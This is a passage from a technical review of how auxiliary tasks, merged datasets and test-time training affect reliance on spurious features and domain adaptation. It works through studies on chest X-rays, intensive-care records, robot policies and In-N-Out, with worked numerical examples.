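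A brief search found no study that trained a model with and without an auxiliary task, tested both versions on a separately collected real dataset, and measured their reliance on a spurious feature. Some recent papers come close:

- *Multitask Auxiliary Network for Perceptual Quality Assessment of Non-Uniformly Distorted Omnidirectional Images* (2025) includes tests across two image databases, but those tests compare whole models. The comparisons with and without auxiliary tasks stay within each database.
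- *MDT-HMTL* reports that an auxiliary disease-stage task improved specificity by 2.2% in detecting heart attacks from pulse signals, in a comparison with a single-task model.
- In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), auxiliary tasks helped language-model-style networks handle longer inputs than they had seen on the main task, and closely related tasks helped most. However, the tasks were artificial ones such as addition and copying text.

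Adding a task often means adding data too, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the experiments in *Enhancing Monocular Depth Estimation with Multi-Source Auxiliary Tasks* (2025), labels for another task from an external dataset generally improved depth estimation, but the same external dataset didn't help when the main dataset was KITTI, a collection of driving scenes.

### Adding a second hospital's data

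Extra data can create a spurious correlation even when the task stays the same. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this with four public collections of chest X-rays, each containing at least 100,000 images. They trained networks to predict nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, using either one hospital's images or two hospitals' images combined. They tested every model on both hospitals and reported accuracy for the worst-performing of four groups, which were patients with and without the condition at each hospital.

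The hospital becomes informative because diseases are more common in some collections than in others. Effusion appears in 40% of the images in CheXpert and 6% of those in PadChest. Knowing the hospital can't help a model decide which patients have effusion within either collection, but it is a strong clue in the merged data.

Suppose a particular shadow is twice as likely in a patient with effusion as in one without. Given the two rates, a patient with the shadow has a 57% probability of effusion in CheXpert and an 11% probability in PadChest. A model that can recognise the hospital would diagnose effusion in the first patient and miss it in the second, even if the shadows were identical.

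Networks can very easily recognise which hospital an image came from. Compton and colleagues trained a network on an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of each image, and it could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy. A simple linear classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features of any of their disease models, including models trained on data from only one hospital. The disease models therefore encoded the hospital whether or not the datasets were merged, but merging made that information useful for predicting disease.

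Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). The study's design makes a fairly high figure likely, because each merged model is compared with both hospitals' own models. If every merged model's accuracy were between those of its two single-hospital counterparts, exactly half of the comparisons would show a fall. When the researchers cut the merged datasets down to the size of the original one, the figure was 51%.

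The pattern of errors provides better evidence. Compton and colleagues divided patients into a shortcut group, which a rule based only on the hospital would classify correctly, and a leftover group, which it would misclassify. In 37 of the 47 cases where merging hurt, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group, as one would expect if the model had started using the hospital.

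A change in the overall disease rate probably contributes too. Adding a hospital where a disease is rare makes it rarer in the whole training set, so a model predicts it less often at every hospital. For most diseases, merging did more harm when the added hospital had a lower rate than the original one. The hospital clue can't explain that difference by itself, because it is equally strong in the merged data whichever hospital came first. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16, which also suggests that the models rarely predicted it. But predicting a disease less often everywhere would improve accuracy on healthy patients at both hospitals, including those in the leftover group, so the lower rate doesn't fully explain the pattern of errors either.

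This case also differs from the cow on the beach because the spurious link doesn't change at test time. The test images come from the same two hospitals, with the same disease rates, so using the hospital as a cue can still raise average accuracy. Compton and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which merging two sources improved average accuracy. The model does worse on particular groups, such as patients with effusion at the hospital where effusion is rare.

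### When balancing the hospitals helped

Compton and colleagues tried to remove the clue by equalising the disease rates. They kept every image from the hospital with the higher rate and discarded disease-free images from the other. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where merging had hurt, but training on the balanced pair gave better results than training on the original hospital alone in only 33 of those 45.

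Balancing helped most when the two disease rates were furthest apart. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the hospital clue, because discarding healthy patients also makes the disease less rare in the training data. Matching CheXpert's effusion rate would also mean discarding about 85,000 of PadChest's 94,000 images without effusion. In 26 of the 61 cases where merging had already helped, balancing made the result worse. When the researchers held dataset size fixed, balancing did worse than not balancing in 16% of all comparisons, rather than 27%.

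Even when disease rates are equal across hospitals, the hospital can still help a model predict disease. Suppose a faint haze on an X-ray could come from a disease or from the scanner at one of two hospitals. If the image came from the hospital with that scanner, the disease is a less likely explanation for the haze, even though it is equally common at both hospitals. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work on this kind of dependence to explain why balancing can fail.

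Some evidence favours pooling data from several hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, links training at several centres to smaller drops in performance at new hospitals, and mentions a study with five hospital datasets where accuracy fell by only about 1.2%. But the review presents this link as a qualitative impression from individual studies, without a controlled comparison.

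### Intensive-care records

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found similarly mixed results with patient records. They predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 training examples and 400 test examples from each hospital. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

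With a logistic regression model, adding data from hospital 443 raised AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a uniform shift towards predicting the more common outcome, here survival, can't explain a fall in AUC. Such a shift might explain the fall in the X-ray study.

Shen and colleagues also tried to predict which hospitals would be useful to add. They trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and treated confident classification as a sign of dissimilarity. At hospital 199, a model trained only on local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding the three least similar hospitals lowered it to 0.826, and adding the three most similar evidently raised it to 0.855, although the paper's text mistakenly attributes the higher figure to the least similar hospitals.

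Adding the three most similar hospitals improved AUC but didn't reliably help every group of patients. It raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues suspect that the drop reflects small samples. They attribute the harmful cases to differences between the hospitals' data in general and don't measure whether the models used spurious features. Their experiments therefore support the claim that extra data can hurt, but not a particular explanation of why.

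### Robots trained on separate collections

Spurious features are easier to isolate in robotics, because researchers can control what each collection of demonstrations contains. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot demonstrations that many teams recorded separately. When three models trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, they all tried to pick up a can of Coke instead. The two tasks came from different parts of the collection, and the models seemed to choose between them by the look of the scene rather than by the instruction.

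The researchers describe how merging can create such a link even if every part is free of it. Suppose the camera angle and the task are unrelated within each of two parts, but the parts share no angles and no tasks. The normalised mutual information between angle and task in the merged data, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, is then

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum, in bits, of the entropies of angle and task within the two parts. If each part has one angle and one task, C is 0 and the angle reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the result is one third. More variety lowers this figure, but the angle still reveals which part a demonstration came from. Only overlap between the parts can remove that information.

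Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in simulation. In the training data, they paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, then swapped the pairings at test time. More variety within each part of the training data and smaller differences between the parts generally made the models rely less on the camera angle. But variety made things worse when each task had its own angle, and going from two angles to ten reduced one model's success rate to zero.

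They repeated the test with a real robot arm, two cameras and two objects. In training, each object appeared from only one camera. When the researchers swapped the pairings, the robot succeeded 20% of the time, and human raters gave it 0.6 on a scale of how strongly it performed the wrong task. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. The success rate rose to 75%, and the wrong-task score fell to zero.

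Those extra demonstrations also gave the robot more training data, which could account for some of the improvement. But in a separate run, the researchers recorded no new demonstrations and instead used an image generator to show the existing ones from the other camera's position. The success rate still rose to 55%, and the shortcut score fell to 0.15.

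## Which auxiliary tasks hurt adaptation to a new domain?

In a self-supervised task, a program can make the labels from the raw data. For example, it can rotate a photograph and have a model predict the angle. Some of these tasks help a lot with adaptation, while others have no effect or make it worse. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (Sun, Tzeng and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for telling them apart.

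### One task on two domains

Their training loss is a multi-task loss with K self-supervised tasks:

L = L_0(S; φ, h_0) + Σ_k L_k(S, T; φ, h_k), for k = 1 to K

S is the labelled source data, T the unlabelled target data and φ the shared encoder. The main head h_0 learns only from the source, while each self-supervised head h_k learns from both domains, in batches that are half source and half target. The researchers tried weighting the tasks separately and found this unnecessary. After training, they discard every head except h_0.

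They settled on three tasks. In rotation prediction, the network predicts whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In flip prediction, it predicts whether the image is upside down, and in patch location, which part of the image a crop came from.

A shared task can bring the two domains' features together because the same head has to work for both. If the encoder represented "upright" one way in the source and another way in the target, one rotation head would have difficulty classifying both. Each head is only a linear layer, whereas a larger head could learn separate rules for the two domains and leave their features far apart.

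The linear head doesn't guarantee alignment, though. A four-way linear classifier responds to at most three independent directions in the feature space, which here has 64 to 512 dimensions. The domains could differ in the other directions without affecting the rotation loss, and the main head might use some of those directions. Adding tasks covers more of these directions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can only check by experiment whether the network has found a separate solution for each domain.

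Using both domains at the same time mattered. A model trained with the self-supervised tasks on the target data alone did barely better than one with no adaptation. Pre-training on the self-supervised tasks and then fine-tuning on the source labels also gave almost no benefit.

### The selection rule

Predicting the auxiliary labels shouldn't require information about irrelevant differences between the domains. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a target domain identical to the source except that every pixel is darker by a constant factor.

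Denoising (restoring a corrupted image) and colourisation (predicting colours from a grey version of the image) can hurt adaptation because success at them depends on brightness and overall appearance. They push the encoder to keep day and dusk images apart, which is the opposite of what adaptation needs. Suppose a patch of sky has a pixel value of 200 by day and 100 at dusk. If the encoder gave both versions the same features, a head that reconstructs pixels would have to output the same number for both. Its best guess under squared error would be 150, which is off by 50 each time. The reconstruction loss can only fall further if the encoder gives the two versions different features.

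The angle of rotation, the flip and the location of a patch don't depend on whether an image shows day or dusk. An encoder can do all three tasks perfectly whether it discards brightness or keeps it. The rule therefore identifies tasks that don't obstruct alignment, but it doesn't guarantee that those tasks produce it.

Sun and colleagues report that colourisation and denoising did little better than no adaptation and were sometimes worse, but they give no figures. They also mention an earlier method, by Ghifary and colleagues (2016), that improved on its baseline with a denoising task run only on the target data. In the dusk example, such a task would never require the encoder to tell the two domains apart, so whether reconstruction hurts adaptation may depend on which data it is run on.

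### Where the chosen tasks worked and failed

The main experiments used seven pairs of image datasets. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, MNIST-M puts MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain everyday objects and animals. The figures are accuracies on the target test set.

| Source → target | No adaptation | With rotation | With all three tasks |
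|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 44.9% | 98.9% | – |
| MNIST → SVHN | 30.5% | 61.3% | – |
| SVHN → MNIST | 92.2% | 85.8% | – |
| MNIST → USPS | 94.7% | 96.5% | – |
| USPS → MNIST | 81.4% | 90.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 75.6% | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 65.6% | 74.0% |

Rotation improved accuracy on six of the seven pairs. The paper claims the best published result on four of them, but its table lists another method at 75.3% on the last pair.

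The fall from 92.2% to 85.8% is negative transfer from a task that satisfies the rule. SVHN images are crops from longer house numbers, so most of them show parts of the neighbouring digits at the sides. The rotation head can find the angle from the position of those fragments, without using the digit in the middle. MNIST has no neighbouring digits, so the features that solve rotation in one domain are useless in the other. Sun and colleagues count both SVHN pairs as failures. They include MNIST → SVHN, where accuracy doubled, because other methods did much better on it. They left out patch location for digits because a network can solve it with a similar shortcut, by detecting which corner contains a white stroke.

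So a second requirement is that solving the auxiliary task should depend on features that the main task also needs. This is harder to judge in advance because it depends on which shortcuts the images contain.

The average score can also rise while some classes get worse. The same team trained a model to label every pixel in frames from a computer game, then tested it on real street scenes. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. Self-supervision raised the average over 19 classes from 25.3 to 28.9. Buildings improved from 39.6 to 69.7, but buses fell from 15.0 to 5.2, motorbikes from 19.4 to 8.1 and traffic lights from 22.7 to 18.7. The auxiliary tasks depend on the content of a whole image or large patch, which may explain why large regions gained most.

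The researchers had no target labels to help them decide when to stop training. At each epoch, they measured the error on held-out source data and the distance between the average source and target features. They divided each measure by its lowest value during the run and picked the epoch with the lowest sum. They did not train on the distance directly, because a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters could easily shrink it without learning anything useful.

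### Matching feature distributions directly

Many other methods train on a measure of distance between the domains. *A Review of Single-Source Deep Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual setup as joint training on a task loss, which uses source labels, and a second loss that addresses the domain shift. The second loss is an auxiliary objective, and it too can hurt the main task.

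One common version uses a domain discriminator, a small network that looks at the features and estimates the probability D that an image came from the target. The discriminator learns to guess correctly while the encoder learns to make it guess wrong. In the form given by Liu, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, the encoder minimises

L_main − λ · E_target[ log(1 − D(φ(x))) ]

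The second term is small when the discriminator classifies target images as source images. Other versions compare statistics of the features, such as their means or covariances, instead of using a discriminator. If any of these methods succeeded completely, the features would have the same distribution in both domains.

Aligning the source and target feature distributions hurts accuracy if the label proportions differ. Suppose half the source photographs show waterbirds and half show landbirds, while 90 of every 100 photographs at a target estuary show waterbirds. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts "waterbird" half the time. If alignment makes the feature distributions identical, it must also predict "waterbird" half the time at the estuary. It therefore misclassifies at least 40 of the 90 waterbirds, and its accuracy can't exceed 60%. A model trained only on the source,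 without alignment, could have classified every image correctly if the birds looked the same in both domains. An appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses the same proportions but gives a ceiling of 20%, which looks like a slip.

The problem is general. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) proves that exact matching forces some target error whenever the label proportions differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a lower bound on the error based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. In the estuary example that bound is at most about 7%, far below the 40% found by counting the birds, so a small bound does not mean the error will be small.

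The effect also shows up in training runs. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained such models on MNIST, USPS and SVHN in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). According to a later revision of *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), target accuracy rose quickly and then fell, even as source accuracy kept improving. The fall was more pronounced when label proportions differed more between the two domains.

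Matching can fail even when the proportions are equal, because it can pair up the wrong classes. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct an example in which the input is a single number x. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. The rule "1 if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" labels both source and target values correctly.

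If the encoder adds 1 to each source value and subtracts 1 from each target value, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match perfectly. But label 1 is in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any classifier is therefore wrong on exactly one of the two domains at every point, so one with no source errors gets every target example wrong.

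An encoder that replaced each target value x with 2 − x would have worked. The domains would still match perfectly, and label 1 would be in the upper half for both. The alignment loss and the source loss are zero with either encoder, so the developer can't use them to determine which one the training has found.

### When a spurious attribute differs

These papers don't work through the case where the domains differ in a spurious attribute, which is closer to the subject of this report. A variant of the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues from the first section illustrates it. Waterbirds and landbirds are equally common in both domains, and the bird's shape identifies its class correctly 84% of the time. The background is easy to recognize and matches the bird in 90% of source images but only 10% of target images.

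| Features that the encoder passes on | Same distribution in both domains? | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | Yes | 84% | 84% |
| Background only | Yes | 90% | 10% |
| Both | No | 93% | 51% |

Without an alignment loss, the model uses both the bird and the background, and classifies 51% of target images correctly. An alignment loss penalises using both, because waterbirds on land are rare in the source and common in the target. If the encoder can only keep or drop each feature, it has to drop one. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both domains, so the alignment loss is the same whichever one the encoder keeps. The main loss is lower with the background, so the encoder drops the bird, and target accuracy falls to 10%.

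An encoder that can combine features can also satisfy the alignment loss by passing on only its final prediction, which is based on both features. That prediction is "waterbird" half the time in each domain, so the distributions match, but target accuracy stays at 51%. Matching the distributions does not favour the bird feature in either case.

Alignment can still be useful when the domains differ in something that doesn't help predict the label in the source, such as the tint of a camera, because removing it doesn't make the label harder to predict there. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues more generally that successful adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

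Relaxing the matching is one remedy for unequal label proportions. The asymmetrically relaxed method limits how much more common any feature value may be in the target than in the source, but sets no limit in the other direction. In the estuary example, waterbirds are 1.8 times as common in the target, so a limit of 1.8 would allow the correct features. The limit wouldn't solve the background problem, because the background-only features match exactly across the two domains and so satisfy any limit.

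Self-supervised tasks avoid part of this problem. The program can rotate every image through all four angles, so the rotation labels have the same proportions in both domains whatever birds appear there. A model can then do the rotation task perfectly without predicting too few waterbirds at the estuary. The stopping rule of Sun and colleagues is more vulnerable to the difference in bird proportions. If waterbird features average +1 and landbird features average −1, the correct features average 0 in the source and 0.8 in the target, and the rule penalizes them for that gap.

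Predicting rotation may also strengthen a spurious feature. Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* that a network can often find the angle of an outdoor photograph from the horizon alone. On images like those in Waterbirds, this task could therefore train the encoder to represent the background in more detail, much as scene recognition did in the cow example.

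### Adapting to a single test image

The methods so far need a collection of target images during training, but the method Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* does not. They first train a network on the source data with a main head and a rotation head. For each test image, they make rotated copies and update the encoder with ten small gradient steps on the rotation loss. The main head then classifies the image using the new features. In the standard version they reset the encoder before the next image, and in the online version they take one step per image and keep the changes.

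They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The standard version always beat a model trained on the same two tasks but not updated at test time. The online version beat the earlier adaptation method of Sun, Tzeng and colleagues on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although that method had access to the whole unlabelled test set from the start. The researchers attribute this to the online encoder, which only has to work on the current domain and can forget the source domain.

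On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with no artificial corruption, the error was 17.4% without the rotation task, 16.7% with it, and 15.9% with both the rotation task and test-time training. These gains are modest compared with the rise in error from the original test set, where the model with the rotation task had an error of 8.1%.

Predicting image rotation as an auxiliary task did not help every class. In a test on video frames, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but stayed at 70.2% on airplanes. Many airplane frames had black margins on two sides that revealed the rotation, which made the task too easy. In others, the airplane was surrounded by sky, and the task was impossible because even a person couldn't have told which way up the picture was.

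Sun, Wang and colleagues also derived a condition for when the method helps. A small step of size η along the auxiliary gradient changes the main loss by about

−η · ⟨∇L_main, ∇L_aux⟩

so the main loss falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. They prove a version of this for smooth convex losses. Their network isn't convex, but across 75 corrupted test sets the inner product still had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in test error.

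The gradients here come from the test images, with their true labels. This explains the apparent disagreement with Mueller and colleagues, who found that gradient conflict during training is almost unrelated to test accuracy. The inner product is therefore a good explanation after the fact, but a developer who has no target labels can't use it.

### Reconstruction at test time

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced rotation with a reconstruction task, the kind that Sun, Tzeng and colleagues had advised against. They hid 75% of the patches in each test image and trained the network for 20 steps to fill in the missing pixels. On ImageNet images with the most severe corruptions, average accuracy over the 15 types rose from about 32% to 43%, and every type improved. The smallest gain was 0.8 points, on brightness, where accuracy was already the highest.

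Test-time training with rotation prediction made the model worse on classes that tend to be photographed from above, such as frogs and lizards, where every orientation looks equally plausible. Reconstruction still helped on these classes.

The order of training probably explains much of the disagreement about reconstruction. Gandelsman and colleagues started with an encoder trained only to reconstruct images, froze it, and trained the main head on its features, so the head relied on features learned through reconstruction. When they instead trained the encoder on both tasks together, average accuracy on the corrupted images was only about 27%, before any test-time training. They say a better recipe for joint training might exist. A third option, fine-tuning the encoder for recognition, worked poorly with test-time training because the reconstruction steps erased features the main head needed.

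So the 2019 rule is sound advice for aligning two domains in one encoder, but it doesn't hold as a general warning against reconstruction. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that reconstruction can improve worst-group accuracy. The evidence that reconstruction helps is weaker for natural shifts than for corruptions. On school portraits taken over more than a century, test-time reconstruction improved accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

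### When test-time training makes a model worse

In *TTT++*, Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) studied how test-time training can fail, using a simulation with two crescent-shaped classes of points. The main task was to identify which crescent a point belonged to, and the auxiliary task was to identify which side of a line it lay on. Test-time training worked when they moved and rotated the test points slightly. Under a large shift, it could improve performance on the auxiliary task while moving the main task's decision boundary further from the correct position.

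They also calculated what happens in the extreme case where adaptation has gone on so long that the features contain nothing about the main label beyond what the auxiliary label reveals. Assuming that the model was perfect on both tasks in training and that the features match across domains, main-task accuracy is

Σ_s P(s) · Σ_m P(m | s)²

where s runs over the auxiliary labels and m over the main labels. For two yes-or-no labels that agree 90% of the time, this gives 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. At 75% agreement it gives 62.5%, and at 50% it gives 50%, which is guessing.

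Liu, Kothari and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary task should be closely related to the main one. Rotation does very badly by this standard because the angle is chosen at random and is therefore unrelated to what the image shows. With ten equally common classes, the formula gives 10%. Since rotation often helps in practice, its benefit must come from adaptation that stops well short of this extreme.

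To fix this, they replaced rotation with contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. They also stored the mean and covariance of the training features and added a loss that keeps the mean and covariance of the test features close to the stored values. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

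| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Synthetic to real objects (VisDA-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 12.1% | 58.7% |
| Test-time training with rotation | 14.3% | 11.0% | – |
| Feature matching alone | 11.9% | 12.1% | 39.6% |
| Contrastive task alone | 10.7% | 9.7% | 25.7% |
| Both | 9.8% | 9.5% | 22.5% |

Feature matching helped a great deal on artificial corruptions but did not help on CIFAR-10.1. On VisDA-C it lowered the average error but more than doubled the error on cars, from 30.6% to 64.8%. The paper doesn't explain the increase. Its theory assumes that label proportions are the same in training and testing, which makes the method vulnerable to the estuary problem, but we don't know whether that caused the errors on cars.

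An auxiliary task that improves joint training can make adaptation worse. *MT3* (2021) used BYOL, a task similar to contrastive learning, and its jointly trained model was 7.3 points more accurate on corrupted images than the earlier model trained with rotation. But adapting the BYOL model to each test image lowered its accuracy by 0.5% on average, whereas adapting the rotation model had raised accuracy by 2.3%. *MT3* proposed training the model so that a single self-supervised step would help. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) takes this further by making the reconstruction task itself something the model learns.

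The number of training steps also matters. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) studied recovering images from incomplete measurements and found that the network overfitted to the test measurement unless training stopped early. Holding back part of the measurement gave a good stopping time because the main task was itself a kind of reconstruction, so the same check isn't available for an image classifier.

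A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that compares self-supervised tasks for test-time training. The nearest was *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which trains a language model on mathematics problems without answers and rewards it for agreeing with its own majority vote. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the model's predictions for nearly every problem narrowed to a single response, which maximizes that reward, but accuracy stayed high. The paper tentatively suggests that on so few problems the model soon agrees with itself completely and stops changing, while a large supply of new problems would keep pushing it towards agreement at the expense of accuracy.

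## Should auxiliary information be an input or something to predict?

The auxiliary tasks in the last section gave the model something extra to predict, but some auxiliary information can also serve as an input. For example, a satellite image has a known location, and public records give the climate there. To classify land cover, a developer can feed the climate data to the model along with the image, or train the model to predict the climate from the image. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared these options. On satellite data, extra inputs raised accuracy in the source domain but lowered it in the target domain, while predicting the same kind of information raised accuracy in the target domain.

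### Three models

Let x be the ordinary input, y the main label and z the auxiliary information. The developer has a few labelled source examples and many unlabelled examples from both domains, and knows z for every example.

- The baseline model learns to predict y from x and ignores z.
- The aux-input model learns to predict y from x and z together.
- The aux-output model learns in two stages. An encoder learns to predict z from x on the unlabelled data, and then a new head learns to predict y from the encoder's features on the labelled data.

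The aux-input model needs z for every new example, whereas the aux-output model needs it only during training.

### Why an extra input helps at home and can hurt elsewhere

Xie and colleagues analyse these models in a setting where everything is linear:

w = Bx

z = Aw + Cu

y = θ_w · w + θ_u · u + ε

The input x contains d numbers, and w contains the k features of x that z and y share. The vector u contains m hidden influences on both z and y that x doesn't capture. For land cover, w might describe how green the ground looks over a year, and u might include rainfall that the images don't capture. The last term, ε, is random noise with variance σ². The distributions of x and u can differ between domains, but A, B, C and the θ weights stay the same.

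The baseline has no access to u, so its expected squared error on the source is at least σ² + σ_u², where σ_u² is the variance that u adds to y. The aux-input model can do better because z contains information about u. If C is invertible, then u = C⁻¹(z − ABx), so x and z together determine u. With enough labels, the aux-input model's error approaches σ². This is why, given enough labels and some technical conditions, the aux-input model has lower error than the baseline on the source with high probability (Proposition 1).

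Example 1 in the paper shows how the advantage can disappear in a new domain. Here x is a single number, and u and z each have two parts:

z₁ = x + u₁, z₂ = u₂, y = x + u₁ + ε

The label is z₁ plus noise, so the correct weight on z₂ is zero. A model fitted to a finite number of labels will give z₂ a small non-zero weight. This weight adds little error in the source domain, where z₂ lies between −1 and 1. In the target domain, z₂ is spread evenly between −R and R, and the added error grows with R².

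With 1,000 labels and σ² = 1, the fitted weight on z₂ is typically off by about 0.06, which adds roughly 0.0013·R² to the squared error. The baseline lacks information about u₁, which adds about 0.33 to its squared error in the target domain. The aux-input model becomes worse than the baseline once R exceeds about 16. More labels raise that threshold, but for any number of labels, a large enough R still makes the aux-input model worse.

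According to the paper, auxiliary inputs can introduce spurious correlations, but Example 1 illustrates a different problem. The formula linking y to x and z is the same in both domains, so an aux-input model with unlimited labels would be the best choice in either. The damage comes from unusually large inputs multiplying a small estimation error. The linear model leaves out the further risk that the formula itself changes between domains, as it would if the same rainfall supported different vegetation on another continent.

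### Why predicting z never hurts in the linear model

Theorem 1 states that the aux-output model's expected error in the target domain is never higher than the baseline's, no matter how the distributions of x and u change.

In pre-training, the best linear prediction of z from x is ABx, because x contains no information about u. The encoder outputs only k numbers, so they must contain the same information as w to produce this prediction. The head then has k weights to estimate instead of d, which avoids the extra error that useless inputs cause when labels are few, even without a shift.

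For a particular test input x′, and with X as the matrix of labelled inputs, the expected errors due to imperfect weights are

baseline: (σ² + σ_u²) · x′ᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x′

aux-output: (σ² + σ_u²) · x′ᵀ Bᵀ (B XᵀX Bᵀ)⁻¹ B x′

After a suitable change of coordinates, the baseline's error is proportional to the squared length of a vector, and the aux-output model's error is proportional to the squared length of that vector's projection onto a smaller space. A projection can't be longer than the original vector, so the aux-output model's error is no larger than the baseline's on every test input, and therefore on every target distribution.

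The benefit can be much larger under a shift. Suppose x has two coordinates and only the first affects z and y. The second has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the source domain. With 100 labels and a noise variance of 1, the baseline's weight on the second coordinate is typically off by about 1. If that coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in the target domain, this mistake adds about 1 to the squared error, roughly doubling it. The aux-output model avoids this because its encoder has already dropped the second coordinate.

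### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- All the relationships and models are linear, and training uses squared error.
- The features of x that affect y all belong to w, and z has enough independent parts to reveal the whole of w.
- The hidden influences u are independent of x and average zero in both domains.
- The formulas that produce z and y are the same in both domains.
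- The developer has unlimited unlabelled data and at least m + d labels.
- The encoder passes on exactly k numbers and doesn't change when the head learns to predict y.

The second condition fails when the auxiliary target shares no features with the main label. Suppose x₁ measures how cow-like an animal looks and x₂ measures how much the background looks like a pasture, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let y = x₁ and z = x₂. An encoder that outputs a single number and learns to predict z will keep x₂ and discard x₁, the feature that determines y.

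If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8 in the source domain, the head learns to predict y as 0.8·x₂, with a squared error of 0.36. If the correlation is −0.8 in the target domain, the error rises to 2.92, which is worse than the error of 1 from always guessing the average. The baseline receives both coordinates and would make no error in this noiseless example. Extra labels can't help the aux-output model because its head never receives x₁. A wider encoder might happen to keep x₁, but predicting the pasture doesn't require it.

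The auxiliary target can depend on features that are irrelevant to y, as long as it also depends on all the relevant ones. For example, a target that described both the animal and the background would satisfy the condition.

### Why this doesn't contradict the harm from joint training

Hu and colleagues argued that a second task can make a model rely on irrelevant features when a label-label confounder links the tasks. The linear model also has a hidden variable, u, that affects both z and y, but u is independent of x, so a model given only x can't use it. In the cow example, by contrast, the image shows the pasture, so a model can use the pasture to predict the label and become less accurate when the link between them changes.

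The two arguments also make different comparisons. The baseline in Theorem 1 uses every coordinate of x, including the irrelevant ones, and the narrow encoder removes some of them. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the second task adds irrelevant features to the encoder.

Training in separate stages isn't enough to prevent harm, since the pasture-only encoder was also trained that way. Theorem 1 assumes that the narrow encoder keeps everything the main label depends on. It also assumes that the average y for a given x doesn't change, so it doesn't cover the changes through which spurious correlations cause harm.

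### The In-N-Out algorithm

In-N-Out tries to combine the aux-input model's accuracy on the source with the aux-output model's accuracy on the target:

1. Train an aux-input model on the labelled source data.
2. Pre-train another model to predict z from x on unlabelled data from both domains.
3. Use the aux-input model to guess labels for the unlabelled source examples, then fine-tune the pre-trained model on these pseudolabels and the real labels.

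In the third step, the pseudolabels have weight λ in the loss and the real labels have weight 1 − λ. The finished model predicts y from x alone, so unusual values of z in the target domain can't affect it directly.

The variation that u causes in the real labels acts as noise when training a model without z, and makes its weights less accurate. The pseudolabels help because the aux-input model that produces them can account for that variation. With σ² = 0 it would predict every source label perfectly, so the unlabelled source data could be used as a huge labelled dataset.

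Theorem 2 extends this to small amounts of noise. With high probability, In-N-Out's excess target error, meaning the amount above the lowest possible error, is at most σ²/(a − bσ²) times that of the aux-output model, where a and b are positive constants that depend on the problem. This factor approaches zero as σ² does. The proof covers a slightly modified algorithm, in which the aux-input model also uses the pre-trained features.

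### Results on faces, crops and land cover

Xie and colleagues tested the models on three datasets. In their CelebA task, unlike the hair-colour task described earlier, the label is gender, the auxiliary information consists of seven attributes such as baldness and heavy makeup, and the target images show people wearing hats.

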